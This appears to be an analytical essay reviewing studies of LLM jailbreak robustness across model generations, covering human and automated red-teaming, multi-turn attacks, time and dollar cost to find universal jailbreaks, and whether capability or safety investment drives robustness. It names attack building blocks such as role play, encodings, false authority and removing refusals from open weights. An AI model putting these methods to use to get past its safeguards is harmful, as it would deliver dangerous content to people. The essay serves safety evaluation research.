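The card adds that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term probably refers to the draft scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic released when it restored access to Fable 5. A severity grade measures how serious a jailbreak is rather than how often attacks work, so this finding cannot be added to a trend in success rates.

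### Human-written prompts on successor models

Prompts written by people can be rerun on newer models, just as automated attacks can. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix of the data company Appen had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half contained only text, and the other half were versions of the same prompts with an image. The researchers sent all of them to four models and later to a successor of each.

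People rated each response on a scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The study's attack success rate is roughly the share of ratings above the lowest level. The table shows this rate, the share of ratings at "moderately harmful" or worse, and the share in which the rater marked the response as a standard refusal, such as a bare statement that the model can't help.

| Older and newer model | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse | Standard refusals |
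|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → 1% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% |

The paper reports inconsistent attack success rates for some of the older models. Its main text gives 4% to 7% for GPT-4o, but its full results table gives 19%, and the counts of individual ratings support the higher figure.

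By the study's measure, GPT and Claude became easier to break, while Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen became harder to break. But the measure counts an attack as successful even if raters found the response only "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. If only moderate harm or worse counts, GPT-5 resisted the attacks slightly better than GPT-4o, and Claude still became easier to break, but by a smaller margin.

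The drop in refusals helps explain the difference. GPT-4o usually gave these prompts a standard refusal, which leaves a rater nothing to object to. GPT-5 almost never did, and most of its responses engaged with the prompt in a way raters found harmless. These longer responses give raters more chances to find something mildly harmful, and the share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5.

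Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve others rated the newer ones, so stricter raters in the second round could also make every new model look worse. Stricter rating cannot be the whole explanation, because Pixtral and Qwen improved. But raters disagreed most often about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, and that distinction determines whether an attack counts as successful in this study. Raters gave identical ratings 79% of the time for GPT-4o and only 62% for GPT-5.

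GPT's rise came entirely from prompts with images. With text alone, the success rate fell from 30% on GPT-4o to 26% on GPT-5, but with images it rose from 9% to 27%. Claude's rate rose for both kinds of prompt, from 12% to 20% with text alone and from 5% to 19% with images. The evidence that the newer model is more vulnerable is therefore stronger for Claude than for GPT, although a change of raters could still explain the small rise in moderate or worse harm.

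## How much effort it takes people to break newer models

Ford and colleagues' testers wrote their prompts once and did not revise them when a model refused. A real attacker can read the refusal and try something else. Skilled people who work this way often break models that look very safe in automated tests.

### People against automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured this gap. It tested four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. RR and Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand tampering with its internal activity, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

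The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three frontier models before the models were released. They worked on 240 requests from HarmBench through an ordinary chat window. One person had 30 minutes per request. If the attempt only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected it, someone else could start over, up to a total of three people. The attacker, a second person and GPT-4o all had to judge an attempt successful for it to count.

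The table compares the attackers with six automated single-message attacks. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Hardened model | Any of six automated attacks | People | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' own tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

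The automated attacks also ranked the models misleadingly. Cygnet looked stronger than RR, but people broke it more often.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the table as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The people could send as many messages as they liked, and about 92% of their successes took more than one, while two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. The study therefore can't separate how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from longer conversations. Hardening also made the models less useful, and one tester found all of them too cautious to want to use.

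### One message or several

Commercial models show a similar gap. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Each model received 2,006 single-message prompts and an average of about 466 adaptive multi-turn attacks. The table shows the success rates for seven of the 15 models.

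| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A newer model can improve on one test but not the other. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the single-message rate fell from 4.7% to 2.7%, but the multi-turn rate stayed at about 24%. The multi-turn rate rose from 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16% for Opus 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had lower rates than Nova Lite on both tests.

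The Nova results also show a problem with the comparison. An attacker who is allowed to send several messages can stop after one, so extra messages alone should never lower the success rate. The multi-turn test must have used different attacks or requests, and that difference may explain part of the rise for the other models too. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might add.

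### Measuring hours instead of success rates

Scale AI's attackers had limited time for each request, and with more time they would probably have overcome more of the models' refusals. When success rates are near 100%, they no longer distinguish weak models from strong ones. Researchers can instead decide in advance what counts as a success and record how much work it takes to achieve it.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, Davies's team compares the effort needed to find universal jailbreaks for two leading models released six months apart. On the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across requests about biological misuse. On the second, the expert needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The two attacks performed about equally well, but the second took roughly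 40 times as long.

This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended domains. The Institute doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same developer. Part of the 40-fold rise could be a difference between developers rather than between generations, because developers differ widely at any one time. Davies says that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

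The harmful topic matters just as much. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. This model would look well protected in a test of biology alone, but a test of only the other categories would show little progress since the first model in the Institute's comparison. Open models have improved much less, since anyone who has the weights can easily train away refusals and switch off separate filters.

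The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

Davies calls time a rough metric. A jailbreak that took a specialist seven hours to develop could take a novice weeks, while anyone who gets hold of the finished attack could use it in minutes. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, so the hours may understate how much stronger the safeguards have become.

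### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures effort in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role play, encodings and appeals to false authority, and combined them into 1,500 static attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500.

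The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for specific technical details, and half are simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

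| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages for attacks that work in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The full report contradicts this, because it lists no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. It lists none for biology on Gemini either, which fits the Institute's finding that developers defend biology most heavily.

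The cost of breaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to calculate because the team found no successful attacks to divide by. It instead estimated a lower bound, using a statistical rule for experiments with no successes. If a share *q* of all possible attacks would work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so after 1,000 failures the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the lower bound.

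The bound applies only to an attacker who searches the same collection in the same way. Someone with a better idea could spend far less. The bound also comes from a more elaborate cost model than the averages of $58 and $278. That model assumes the attacker screens each attack cheaply and then confirms the promising ones, and it adjusts for near-duplicates. Under it, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The gap between the stronger and weaker models is still large, but for Gemini it is closer to 25- to 45-fold than a hundredfold.

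All these figures include the price of queries but not the work of building the tools. They also depend on what developers charge, so a model could look more robust only because it costs more to use.

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 responses and found that the judges counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the jailbreaks, even a perfect attack would average only 67%. The errors can't be that uniform, since the same judges found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the team probably still undercounted.

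The rate of missed jailbreaks is based entirely on responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 200 sampled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak, so the sample can't show how often the judges would miss one on a Claude or GPT model.

The team left out adaptive attacks, which it says can be particularly effective against robust targets. This is a bigger limitation for the two strongest models. Franco's adaptive tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests, which shows that the model's safeguards have gaps, though this is far from a universal jailbreak.

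The leaderboard also provides little information about progress between generations. The test found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so it cannot show whether the successors are safer. Results for Grok were mixed. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

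### Capability or investment

The Institute doubts that greater capability explains much of the progress in making models harder to jailbreak, though a more capable model could be better at seeing through a disguised request. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097).

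The AI Security Institute instead credits the effort companies put into safeguards, such as extra safety training, filters that monitor conversations, and quick fixes for reported universal jailbreaks. The model that took five hours to break in biology and 10 minutes elsewhere is good evidence for this, because its general capability was the same in both tests. Biology may also be easier to defend, as the Institute suggests filters can be stricter on topics with fewer harmless uses.

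*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives capability a much larger role. The researchers had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human attackers. They first trained away the attacking models' safeguards so that these models wouldn't refuse. Each attack had up to 25 tries on each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the best method's success rate for each pair.

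More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between the two. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and converted both test scores and success rates with the logit function, logit(*x*) = ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The relationship is then a straight line:

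gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The typical values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. An attacker exactly as capable as its target has a gap of zero and a predicted success rate of 31%. The predicted rate is 72% at a gap of +1 and 7% at a gap of −1.

Panfilov and colleagues use the line to forecast how well human attackers will do, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They forecast a success rate of about 64% against a model that scores 80% and 11% against one that scores 95%. If this is right, human attackers will become steadily less effective once models surpass them.

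No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast depends on a test score being a good substitute for human skill. People also learn from one request to the next, which the four methods don't do. The success rate after 25 tries can fall while experts with hours to spend still succeed every time, as the Institute's experts did. The formula also implies that models already in use become easier to break each time a stronger open model appears, because people can use it to write the attacks.

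The exceptions were four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which supports the Institute's view that investment matters. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Among the other models, the effects of capability and safety training are hard to separate because a developer's newer models usually have more of both. The Institute's report concentrates on frontier models, while Panfilov's targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. A link that is clear across a wide range of capability can be faint among models near the top. HarmBench found no link within model families, though it compared models by size rather than test scores.

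Conley and Chang write that meta-analyses link single-message success rates to growing capability rather than real progress in safety. They cite *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models with higher general capability also scored higher on safety benchmarks. Scores on many benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including scores on older robustness tests that alter the wording of ordinary questions. On one of these tests, AdvGLUE, the correlation was 65.5%.

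The results for jailbreaks don't support Cisco's reading. Ren and colleagues ran three sets of static jailbreaks on chat models and scored each model by the share of attacks that failed, so a higher score meant a safer model. The scores' correlations with capability were −31% for human-written templates, −43% for an automated tree search and −28% for GCG. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues cite the same study in support of their finding that attacks work less well on capable models, but they appear to have misread the minus sign.

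The four early Llama models may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues included at least two of them, which lowered the correlation because they were only modestly capable but strongly resisted jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues excluded all four when fitting their forecast.
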